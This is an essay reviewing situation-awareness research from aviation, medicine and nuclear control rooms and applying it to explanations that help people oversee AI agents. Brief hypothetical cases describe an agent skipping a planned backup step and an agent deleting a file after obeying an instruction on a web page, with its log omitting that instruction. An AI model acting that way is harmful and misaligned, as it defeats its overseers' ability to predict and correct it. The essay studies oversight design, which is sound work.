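# Noticing, understanding and predicting: three separate targets for explanations used in AI oversight

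## The three levels of situation awareness and the explanations that match them

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of a changing situation. The concept developed in aviation, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have since applied it to air traffic control, health care, emergency management and the oversight of artificial intelligence. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into the three levels most people now use: perception (noticing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding what they mean) and projection (predicting what comes next). An overseer, the person responsible for monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed, may correspondingly have to know what the system did, why it did it, or what it will do, and an explanation of one can be useless for the others. Here the term refers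 to the human's awareness, although AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

### What pilots asked of automated cockpits

Pilots faced these needs when computers took over much of the work of flying an airliner. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was highly automated for its time. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

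Later researchers often cite Earl Wiener's cockpit observations for a few questions about automation. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, list four: what the automation is doing now, why it is doing that, how the pilot got here, and what the automation will do next. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extend Wiener's list with remarks from their own work with pilots, including "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and a warning that changes creep in unless you stare at the automation.

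A pilot who asks what the autopilot is doing wants a fact, and a label on a display may be enough. A pilot who asks why it is doing that already has the fact and needs the reason. Someone who knows both may still not know what it will do next. Answering "How did I get into this mode?" requires both the history (which mode changes happened, and when) and the cause. The cause can be obscure because the automation sometimes changes mode without an instruction just beforehand, based on its internal logic, the sensed conditions and earlier pilot inputs.

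Woods and Sarter call the result an automation surprise. The crew's understanding of the automation drifts from what it is set up to do, and the crew usually finds out from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent, or climbs through its target altitude. By then the crew may have little time to recover.

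After an accident, reviewers who know the whole story tend to ask how the crew could have missed a critical piece of information, misunderstood something so logical, or failed to see that one thing would lead to another. These questions closely parallel perception, comprehension and projection. Woods and Sarter argue that such comments are easy to make in hindsight, when somebody else has already put the data together.

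### Endsley's definition, with one flight as the example

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written with military operations in mind, quotes Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, within a certain area and period. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning". Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

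Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, offers an example of each. Its flight computer ran a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer on the tail. A faulty sensor on the left side was sending MCAS false data about the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The crew did not know that MCAS existed.

Perception may have failed in the handover between the pilots. MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the captain brought it back up with a thumb switch, without mentioning it. Barshi and colleagues think the first officer may have been unaware of this struggle. Then the first officer took the controls, did not correct strongly enough, and the aircraft dived.

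The alerts required comprehension. The captain's control column shook continuously from take-off, which is the standard warning that the aircraft is about to stall. Other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed on altitude and airspeed. Together, these alerts meant that one side's instruments were receiving bad data and that the aircraft was probably flying normally, but a pilot could notice every alert without reaching that conclusion.

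An example of projection is predicting whether pulling back on the column would stop the nose-down movement. Pulling back cut the motor if the autopilot was driving the stabilizer, but did nothing if MCAS was driving it. Barshi and colleagues point out that a designer could predict this behaviour completely, but it looked random to a pilot who could not tell which program was active.

The levels depend on one another less strictly than their numbering suggests. Missing a fact usually undermines both understanding and prediction, but people can sometimes predict what they don't understand. A pilot who has felt the nose drop after every correction can expect the next drop without knowing the cause. Such a prediction holds only while the pattern continues. On this flight, the pattern depended on the position of the wing flaps, since MCAS acted only when they were up.

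### What awareness rests on, and what it does not guarantee

Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can take in and interpret. Attention limits perception most directly, because nobody can watch every indication at once. Working memory, where a person briefly holds and combines a few facts, limits the other two levels. The pilot has to keep the shaking column, the airspeed disagreement and the altitude disagreement in mind at the same time to work out what they mean together.

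Stress reduces working memory capacity. Barshi and colleagues argue that a stall warning a few feet above the ground has this effect because it causes fear. The first officer of flight 610 failed to respond when the captain called for the first items of a checklist, and later had trouble finding the checklist. Barshi and colleagues consider both likely symptoms of stress.

People get around these limits with mental models. A mental model is a person's lasting set of beliefs about how a system works, which the person uses to interpret and predict it. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, writes that a mental model directs attention to the information that matters and lets a person combine that information to understand the situation and forecast what will happen. A pilot with a good model of the trim system would know where to look and what a given movement implied. The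 Lion Air crew's model did not include MCAS, and closer attention to the instruments would not by itself have added it.

A mental model is still not the same as awareness. The engineer who designed an autopilot has an excellent mental model of it but has no awareness of what it is doing on a flight they aren't monitoring. Awareness has to change as fast as the situation does, whereas a mental model changes slowly.

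Endsley also distinguishes awareness from the work of reaching it. She calls awareness "a state of knowledge" and the work situation assessment, in a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*. A pilot scanning the instruments is doing situation assessment, and can scan diligently but still end up with a false picture.

Situation awareness is also separate from decisions and results. A well-informed pilot can choose badly, or choose well but have too little altitude to recover. A pilot can also perform well without full awareness. The captain of flight 610 kept the aircraft in the air through all those activations, and Barshi and colleagues suggest he was perhaps not fully conscious of doing so. On average, though, awareness and performance go together. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

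### Three kinds of explanation

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) sort explanations of AI systems into three kinds, one for each level of situation awareness, extending a preliminary version of the scheme from 2020. They define an explanation broadly, as the information a person needs to work out a system's rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and its future behaviour. It can concern the system's inputs, its internal model or its outputs, so even a plain readout of what a robot just did counts as an explanation.

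| Level | What the explanation covers | Question it answers | Example: a classifier | Example: an agent or robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the system did or is doing, and what it decided | What? | The input data and the resulting class | The action taken, or the information the robot had about the world |
| Comprehension | Why it acted that way, and what this means for its goals | Why? | The features that weighed most in this result | Goals, constraints, rules, costs or rewards |
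| Projection | What it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what a different outcome would require | What if? How? | The effect of changing an input | The next actions, or the effect of adding a constraint |

Perception is easy to support when a system outputs a single label, but Sanneman and Shah think the main difficulty for systems with many inputs and outputs is picking out the few that matter to the particular user.

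In the comprehension row, Sanneman and Shah draw on Tim Miller's argument that people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. They want to know why the system did this and not that, so a useful answer depends on guessing the alternative. Sanneman and Shah also moved the system's goals into this row from level 1, where the transparency model of Chen and colleagues puts them, because goals help to explain current actions.

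Projection covers forward simulation and backward reasoning. Users simulate forward to predict the effects of a change, such as how a robot's plan would differ if they added a constraint. They reason backward to find what would produce a desired outcome, such as the range of inputs that would lead a neural network to a given classification.

Sanneman and Shah's levels closely, but not exactly, match Endsley's. Endsley's projection concerns the near future, while Sanneman and Shah also include circumstances that may never arise. This addition suits AI oversight, because someone deciding whether to approve a system may care more about how it would handle unusual inputs than about what it will do next. Comprehension also changes, from understanding what the facts mean to understanding why the system acted.

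Their worked example, a rover that searches another planet for water, still uses "comprehension" partly in its older sense. The engineer watching over the rover needs its current battery level (perception), the battery use of its present path and of each scientific task (comprehension), and the charge that would remain after each possible task (projection). Battery use counts as comprehension because a battery reading means little until the engineer can compare it with what the work will consume. A designer who took comprehension to mean only "reasons for the output" would leave battery use out, because it hardly answers "why?".

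Sanneman and Shah distinguish a good explanation from the situation awareness it supports. They also say that awareness supports the joint performance of human and AI but does not ensure it. To find out what a user needs, they propose goal-directed task analysis, which works down from a person's goals to the decisions and information those goals require. They propose checking the result with questions in the style of SAGAT, a test in which the person answers questions about a simulation while it is frozen.

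### Cases near the boundaries

Showing a user a plan supports perception when the system's job is to produce the plan, because the plan is then the system's output. If an agent is carrying out the plan, showing the same steps supports projection, because the user can see what the agent will do next.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by planning and using tools, lists six steps for moving a company's database. If the overseer asked only for a proposal, they just need to understand the list. Once the agent starts, the overseer relies on the list to predict what the agent will do. If the agent skips the fourth step, the backup, that prediction was wrong, however well the overseer understood the list.

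A person can also know the reasons for one decision without being able to predict others. An explanation of a single decision, often given in relation to one alternative, may reveal only a small part of the system's model. The scientist on the rover team might learn that a rock's colour contributed to its classification. That explains why the rover chose that class, but not how it would classify the same rock in different light, which Sanneman and Shah list as separate information at the level of projection. Reasons can help with prediction when there are enough of them and they cover the right cases, but Sanneman and Shah warn that this may be intractable for very complex systems.

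Even some answers to "why?" belong in the perception row. Certain agents explain their actions by citing either a belief or a goal. Sanneman and Shah class "The path ahead was blocked" as perception because it reports what information the agent had, and "To save battery" as comprehension because it gives a goal. In ordinary speech, both would pass as reasons. The distinction matters for oversight because an agent can pursue the right goal from a false belief, and correcting a false belief is quite different from correcting a bad goal.

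The last example comes from work by Dragan and colleagues on robot movement. A legible movement lets an observer infer the robot's goal, which is comprehension. A predictable movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, so it corresponds to projection.

### Live displays and explanations after the fact

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, draws another distinction, between explainability and transparency, based on when the information arrives and what it changes. Explainability often looks backward, focuses on why, and is separate from the system's actions and outputs. Transparency works in real time as part of the operator's interface and serves a much wider set of needs: what the system knows about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will or can do in the near future, and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. Transparency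 in this sense therefore covers all three levels of situation awareness, and both approaches can include reasons.

Sanneman and Shah count a live display of an agent's current step as an explanation, while Endsley counts it as transparency, which she explicitly distinguishes from explainability.

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley describes transparency as current and prospective, and explainable AI as primarily retrospective and directed at building mental models. The two therefore support awareness by different routes. A live display changes what the overseer knows now, while an explanation read afterwards changes what the overseer believes about the system in general, which helps the next time. The remedies that Barshi and colleagues suggest for the 737 MAX follow the same division. A conspicuous indication of the active mode, or an alert, would have supported the pilots' awareness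 during the flight, while education would have shaped their mental model beforehand.

The choice between the two routes depends mainly on how much time the overseer has. The National Academies say that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. In fast-moving situations, such as when an overseer has ten seconds to stop an agent, decisions will therefore rest mainly on the live display, and explanations will mostly improve the overseer's mental model for later. When there is time to read, such as when an overseer reviews the agent's log the next morning, both the display and explanations can affect the decision directly.

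If a system's behaviour changes with further training, the overseer's mental model goes out of date, perhaps without the overseer noticing. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* concludes that real-time transparency matters more for systems that keep learning, because a display can reflect the system as it is now. It also cites Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form very inaccurate mental models of AI systems and that these models are hard to correct.

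Not everyone accepts the emphasis on live displays. According to the National Academies, Miller (2021) argues that people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate an AI system as it runs, so they have to gain the understanding beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. Supporters of live displays also assume that attention is scarce, but conclude that the display must therefore provide the understanding. The National Academies present their own position as the committee's opinion and call for research on which information belongs before, during or after an operation. Treating the position as opinion seems right, since the answer probably depends on how fast the system acts and how much else the overseer has to do.

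## Which level fails most often in recorded errors

Knowing which level of awareness fails most often would help a designer decide where to start. Since the 1990s, researchers have sorted the errors in accident and incident reports by level. In every count described below, the most common errors were in perception, meaning that someone did not take in a fact that mattered. But these researchers studied only cases that had already gone wrong, and nobody counted the occasions when awareness did not fail.

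### Endsley's taxonomy of errors

Most of the counts use a taxonomy that Endsley published in 1995. It lists five causes of failed perception, three of failed comprehension and two of failed projection, and some versions add "other" to the last two levels. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the causes with reports that hospital staff submitted anonymously to a German reporting system. Most of the examples below come from those reports, but the thruster example comes from shipping and the forgetting example from air traffic control.

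| Level | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The information was not available | A ship's bridge had no indicator for a faulty thruster |
| | The information was hard to detect | A syringe pump showed the drug's name in small type |
| | The person did not monitor or observe it | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and missed a fall in blood pressure |
| | The person misperceived it | Someone mistook a starch solution for saline |
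| | The person forgot it | A busy controller forgot something noticed earlier |
| Comprehension | Missing or poor mental model | An anaesthetist knew that the surgeon would use a stapler and that a catheter lay in the airway, but did not connect the two |
| | Wrong mental model | Staff misunderstood how an unfamiliar pump worked and gave a large dose by accident |
| | Over-reliance on default values | A nurse prepared ketamine at its usual strength although the order specified another |
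| Projection | Missing or poor mental model | A patient had a visible scar from an earlier tracheostomy, but the anaesthetist did not expect trouble inserting a breathing tube |
| | Over-projection of current trends | A stable patient collapsed unexpectedly after the surgeon applied bone cement |

By definition, a comprehension error requires that the person had the relevant facts, and a projection error requires that the person also understood them. Reviewers often can't tell from a short report whether these conditions were met. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a patient without an arterial line, a catheter that measures blood pressure continuously. One reviewer could say the anaesthetist lacked the blood pressure data, which is a perception error. Another could say the anaesthetist misjudged what the patient would need and so decided against the line, which is an error of comprehension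 or projection.

### Counts from aviation, shipping, drilling and medicine

Endsley first applied the taxonomy to accidents at major US airlines. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) reports that 88% of the accidents associated with pilot error involved a problem with awareness. Of the 32 awareness errors, 72% were at perception, 22% at comprehension and 6% at projection.

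Jones and Endsley followed in 1996 with a study of reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA programme in which pilots and controllers voluntarily describe incidents. The largest single cause of errors was failing to monitor or observe available information, which accounted for 37.2% of them in the version of the results in Endsley's 1999 handbook chapter, *Situation Awareness in Aviation Systems*.

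Endsley and Rodgers separate out the 33 reports from this study that involved air traffic controllers. Their percentages fit a total of 48 errors (33 at perception, nine at comprehension and six at projection), so some reports must have contained more than one. In 17 of the 48 errors, the controller failed to monitor available information, and in nine of those 17, another task had distracted the controller.

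Sandhåland, Oltedal and Eid (2015), in *Situation awareness in bridge operations*, studied 23 collisions between service vessels and offshore installations on the Norwegian continental shelf. They found awareness errors in 18 of them, with 13 at perception, four at comprehension and one at projection. The percentages at each level are the same as in the airline accidents. They also cite an analysis of 135 offshore drilling cases with a similar pattern.

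The results look different in medicine. Schulz and colleagues found an awareness error in 163 of their 200 reports. They placed the error at perception in 38% of all 200 reports, at comprehension in 31.5% and at projection in 12%. The table converts these figures to shares of the 163 errors so that they match the other rows. It also includes 266 anaesthesia malpractice claims over death or brain damage. Reviewers found an awareness error in 198 of them.

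| Records | Number | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline accidents | 32 errors | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Voluntary aviation reports, 1996 article | 143 reports | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Voluntary aviation reports, 1999 chapter | not comparable | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Controllers in the same study | 48 errors | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Offshore drilling | 135 cases | 67% | 20% | 13% |
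| North Sea collisions | 18 errors | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Anaesthesia and critical-care reports | 163 errors | 47% | 39% | 15% |
| Anaesthesia malpractice claims | 198 claims | 42% | 29% | 29% |

Two rows give different results for what is supposedly the same aviation study. Schulz and colleagues cite the 1996 journal article for a split of 76.3%, 20.3% and 3.4%, whereas the figures in the 1999 chapter add up to 80.2%, 16.9% and 2.9%. If the chapter covers only pilots and the article covers pilots and controllers together, that could explain only part of the difference. A combined share must fall between those of the two groups, but the article's 20.3% for comprehension is higher than both the chapter's 16.9% and the controllers' 19%. Endsley and Rodgers also put the study at 146 reports, not 143, so my best guess from the published numbers is that either the set of reports or the coding was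 revised.

 The gap is too small to change any conclusion here.

The gap between aviation and anaesthesia is larger, and the way Schulz and colleagues coded the reports probably does not explain it. They recorded one error per report, and when errors at several levels were connected, they counted only the most basic one. This rule raises perception's share of the errors, yet that share is still smaller in their study than in aviation.

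They offer two explanations. The first is that hospitals standardise staffing and training less than airlines do, and comprehension and projection depend heavily on what a person has learned. The second is that a pilot always has an altimeter, while an anaesthetist has to seek out information and decide whether an invasive measurement is justified. The second explanation is less convincing, because having to look for information should lead to more perception errors, not fewer.

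The order of the levels in anaesthesia is also uncertain. The two reviewers agreed in 90% of cases on whether an awareness error had occurred, but in only 67% on its level. Their kappa for the level, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48. Perception leads comprehension by only 13 errors in the final count, and the reviewers initially disagreed about roughly 50, so another pair might well have put comprehension first.

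Voluntary reports are also incomplete. Endsley and Rodgers warn that the controllers' reports are not representative and often contain too little information to establish why an error occurred. Schulz and colleagues say that hospital staff rarely describe the human side of an incident and report less when a severe complication might lead to a lawsuit. This may partly explain why projection failures make up a larger share of the malpractice claims, although the two sets differ in other ways too.

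### Why these shares are not failure rates

In the 1999 figures, 80.2% of errors are failures of perception. In the other 19.8%, the person had the facts, and most of these errors (16.9 of the 19.8 percentage points, or 85%) are failures of comprehension. These figures cover only reported errors, so they exclude every flight on which a pilot noticed something, understood it and had nothing to report. They therefore do not show that pilots who notice the facts usually misunderstand them, or that perception is the step most likely to fail.

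Calculating a failure rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. In 1993, US en route air traffic control centres handled about 37 million aircraft and recorded 430 errors in which controllers let aircraft get too close, an overall rate of about one error per 86,000 aircraft. But the incident reports don't include the total number of facts controllers had to notice or situations they had to interpret.

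Suppose that in one month a controller misses 80 of 10,000 facts, misinterprets 17 of 100 unusual situations, and gets 3 of 10 difficult predictions wrong. The errors split 80, 17 and 3, almost exactly as in the 1999 chapter. But the failure rates are 0.8%, 17% and 30%, so the controller is best at perception, the level with the most errors, and worst at projection.

The order of the levels would normally stay the same if every occasion called for all three steps and errors were rare. But many facts need little interpretation once someone has noticed them. Endsley and Rodgers raise the same problem about workload. Several studies found more controller errors at low and moderate workload than at high workload, but high workload may simply be less common.

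When someone fails to notice something, the record also doesn't show whether they would have understood it. Schulz and colleagues describe a case in which nobody attached a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the clinician did not realise that the patient's oxygen was falling. They coded only the perception error, though the clinician might also have misunderstood a low reading.

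This uncertainty affects all 76 perception errors in their study. The reports are compatible with comprehension being a weakness in as few as 63 of the 163 cases (39%), if all of those clinicians would have understood the missing fact, or as many as 139 (85%), if none of them would have.

An error coded as a failure to notice can also begin as a failure to understand, because people's mental models guide where they look. In two of the North Sea collisions, the crew thought they were steering manually while the autopilot was on, and Sandhåland and colleagues coded both as failures to monitor. A crew that feels sure of the steering mode has little reason to check it, so the error may have begun with a false belief. Sandhåland and colleagues also coded only the error closest in time to the collision, which can leave out an earlier misunderstanding.

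### The objection that "loss of awareness" only renames the error

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object to this style of explanation. They argue that human factors researchers rely on "folk models", which replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts. Such models are also hard to falsify, and people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example is complacency about automation, but the objection applies equally to "loss of situation awareness".

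If an investigator's only evidence that a crew lost awareness of their position is that their ship hit a platform, the lost awareness can't also explain the collision. The studies above come close to this circular reasoning. Schulz and colleagues first identified the critical action in each report and then asked whether poor awareness had led to it. Sandhåland and colleagues describe the officers' assessments as inadequate "as judged by the subsequent collisions".

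*Three quarters of preventable patient harm stems from situation awareness breakdowns*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, goes further and describes at least three quarters of errors in medicine as "human errors, or ultimately situation awareness errors". A hospital cannot learn what to fix from this change of name.

Hindsight, which Woods and Sarter warn about, makes the problem worse. Dekker (2002) urges investigators to work out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Schulz and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of hindsight and say that their categories describe errors that occur in individuals without implying that the individuals caused them.

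Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings. They also argued that awareness is distinct from performance and helps with diagnosis, because poor awareness and excessive workload call for different remedies.

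The reply is persuasive about experiments. A researcher can stop a simulation, ask the pilot for the altitude, and discover a wrong answer before anything has gone wrong. The researcher can then check whether pilots with wrong answers fly worse, so the claim can be tested and could prove false. The reply is much less persuasive about the counts in this section, because nobody measured awareness before those accidents and incidents. Reviewers inferred it afterwards from written accounts.

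Some categories in the taxonomy are easier to verify than others. Anyone can check whether a ship's bridge had an indicator for a thruster, but labeling an error "over-reliance on default values" requires a guess about somebody's reasoning. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

### What applies to people who oversee AI

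People often fail to look at information they already have, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI oversight. This failure was the largest single cause of errors among pilots and controllers, and it accounted for eight of the 18 errors in the North Sea collisions. Sandhåland and colleagues report the same pattern in earlier studies of drilling and marine transport.

More information or a better explanation does little to help someone who isn't looking. Of the eight failures to monitor, Sandhåland and colleagues linked five to poor planning, four to poor communication, four to distractions and only two to inadequate design. An overseer who approves an AI agent's actions while answering messages has much the same problem as an officer who takes a phone call near a platform.

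Twelve of the 18 North Sea errors concerned the vessel's own technical status, such as its steering mode, rather than the sea or the platform. Someone overseeing an AI agent can make the same kind of mistake about the agent's permissions, or about whether it is working on a test copy or the live database. In all four comprehension errors, the crew misunderstood the technical system and the investigators blamed insufficient training, so a clearer status display might not have been enough.

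Endsley and Rodgers also studied people watching a situation someone else controlled, which resembles AI oversight more closely. Twenty controllers watched re-creations of 14 real errors, and the researchers twice blanked the screen and asked about the aircraft. Controllers could report less when there were more aircraft, and seemed to neglect some aircraft and details to keep track of the more important ones. Someone supervising many AI agents may do the same, although the study did not compare watching with active control.

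The percentages should not be applied to AI oversight. In these studies, comprehension mostly meant understanding the state of a patient, a ship or the traffic. In AI oversight it also means understanding why the system acted, and none of the counts measured how often people get that wrong. These errors may also be harder to discover. A collision is hard to miss, but if an AI system reaches an acceptable result for a bad reason, people may not notice the error and so won't report it. A log of AI incidents could therefore undercount comprehension errors even more than these records do.

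The level of an error also does not determine which explanation would have prevented it. Suppose an agent deletes a file because it followed an instruction on a web page, and its log omits the instruction. The taxonomy would class the overseer's error as perception because the information was not available, even though the overseer may know that the agent deleted the file and only lack the reason.

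Organisations that oversee AI agents could collect better data than the aviation researchers had, because software can record every action an overseer reviews, including those that cause no trouble. By checking a random sample of the approved actions, these organisations can estimate how often overseers approve bad ones. To find out whether an overseer failed to notice a bad action, misunderstood it or failed to foresee its effects, they would still have to ask the overseer, preferably before the overseer learns how it turned out.

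## How automation weakens each level in cockpits and control rooms

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it becomes a supervisor and often knows less about what is going on. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), people overseeing automation are slow to detect that something has gone wrong, and then slow to diagnose it and step in. The report attributes this to displays that give too little feedback, the difficulty of staying vigilant (vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes), and the change from working with information to passively receiving it.

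Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum in which operators' awareness falls as automation becomes more reliable, so they are less able to take over on the rare occasions when they must. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, add that manual skills decay from lack of use. An operator who notices and understands a failure may therefore still handle it badly.

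### Perception: the Everglades crash

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude, and flew out over the Everglades while they worked on the light. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought one pilot had probably pushed against the control column by accident, which switched off the altitude hold but left the autopilot on. The aircraft began to descend so gently that nobody felt it.

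At 1,750 feet a half-second chime sounded at the flight engineer's station, but the engineer had gone below the cockpit to look at the nose wheel, and neither pilot reacted. The aircraft flew into the swamp, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. The nose wheel had been down, and its indicator light had failed because the bulbs had burned out.

The Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. The altimeters were working, so in Endsley's taxonomy this is a failure to observe available information. But the feedback about the automation was also poor. The investigators found a mismatch between the two autopilot computers, so the first officer's panel may have continued to show the altitude hold as engaged. The warning chime was also easy to miss, because it was brief and sounded at an empty seat.

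Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific in the 1980s after one engine gradually lost power. The autopilot corrected for the loss, so the crew did not notice it until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the jet fell thousands of feet. A pilot flying by hand would have had to make the same corrections and would probably have wondered why they were needed.

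Pilots can miss a change even on a display they are looking at. In a simulator study described in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) switched off the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some indications disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time them precisely. They suggest that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a problem.

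One remedy is to alert operators through a sense other than sight. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter signaled unexpected changes in a simulated cockpit's automation with visual cues, vibrations on the skin, or both. Participants detected more of the changes and responded faster when the signal included vibration. The vibration did not interfere with the visual tasks they were doing at the same time.

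Control rooms often have the opposite problem of too many signals. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. The usual remedy is alarm rationalisation, in which engineers review every alarm, remove those that require no action and rank the rest. A widely used guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends averaging no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Meeting these limits keeps the number of alarms to what an operator can reasonably handle, but it doesn't show that operators understand the remaining alarms.

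### Comprehension: the relief valve at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reconstructed what followed. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor then shut down as designed. About ten seconds after the valve opened, the pressure had dropped enough for it to close, and the control system cut the power holding it open, but the valve stuck open.

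A light on the control panel went out at that moment, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light depended on the electrical power to the valve, so it showed only that the valve had been commanded to shut. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity.

The panel did not show the valve's true position, so this was partly a failure of perception. I would still class it as mostly a failure of comprehension, because the operators had other evidence of a leak. The pressure in the cooling system was low, and the pipe leading away from the valve was hot. One of the plant's emergency procedures treated a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The operators testified that the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, so they did not find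 the reading alarming.

The operators also misread a working instrument. Coolant was escaping through the valve at the top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, yet the water level in the tank was rising. Their training had taught them to worry about the system filling completely with water, and they took the high level to mean that it contained too much. They cut back the emergency pumps that had automatically started to replace the lost coolant. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if they had left those pumps running.

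More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Fewer alarms would have made the evidence easier to find, but someone would still have had to work out what low pressure, a hot pipe and a high water level meant together.

US regulators afterwards required plants to install a direct indication of whether such valves are open, but the rule covered only that type of valve in nuclear plants. At Milford Haven, fifteen years after the accident, a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. It is easy to make the same mistake in an AI agent's log. If the entry "backup completed" means only that the agent issued the backup command, it can mislead the overseer in the same way that the Three Mile Island light misled the operators.

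### Two experiments on what operators understand

Accidents can't show whether automation itself reduces awareness, because nobody knows what the same crew would have understood without it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants solved car navigation problems with help from a simulated expert system, a program that recommends decisions. There were five degrees of automation:

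- the person decided alone
- the system made recommendations, and the person decided
- the system decided, but acted only if the person agreed
- the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it
- the system decided and acted without the person

The researchers measured awareness by asking participants questions about the situation, then made the expert system fail so that participants had to decide for themselves. After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had kept some role in the process. Low awareness was correlated with these slower decisions.

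In a 1996 chapter, *Automation and Situation Awareness*, Endsley reports that automation weakened participants' comprehension but not their perception. They still knew the basic data but had a weaker grasp of what the data meant for their goals, so a failure to look is unlikely to explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route can skip working out how the facts bear on the choice, which they would have to do if they were choosing themselves. Perception might suffer more over a long shift, since a short laboratory task gives people little time to become bored.

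A later experiment points to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided control into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) and defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the human, the computer or both. The table below leaves out monitoring, which the human and computer shared at every level except the first (human only) and the last (computer only).

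| Level of automation | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Lower |
| 2. Action support | Human | Human | Both | Lower |
| 3. Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer | Lower |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Human | Both | Lower |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Human | Computer | Lower |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Higher |
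| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer | Lower |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

Kaber and Endsley's 1997 article, written for process-safety engineers, describes the same experiment in more detail. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions about perception, comprehension and projection.

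Comprehension was the only level of awareness that differed significantly. Students better understood which tasks had priority and which were complete when the computer selected the strategy, either alone or with them. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, arguing that students who had to monitor, plan and select had little time left to take in the boxes.

I think the two experiments are compatible. Making a decision oneself builds understanding, but it also takes time. In the navigation task, automation mostly removed the thinking, while in the box task, people were overloaded and automation gave them time to follow what was happening. Whether automation increases or reduces an overseer's understanding would then depend on how busy they were before automation. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

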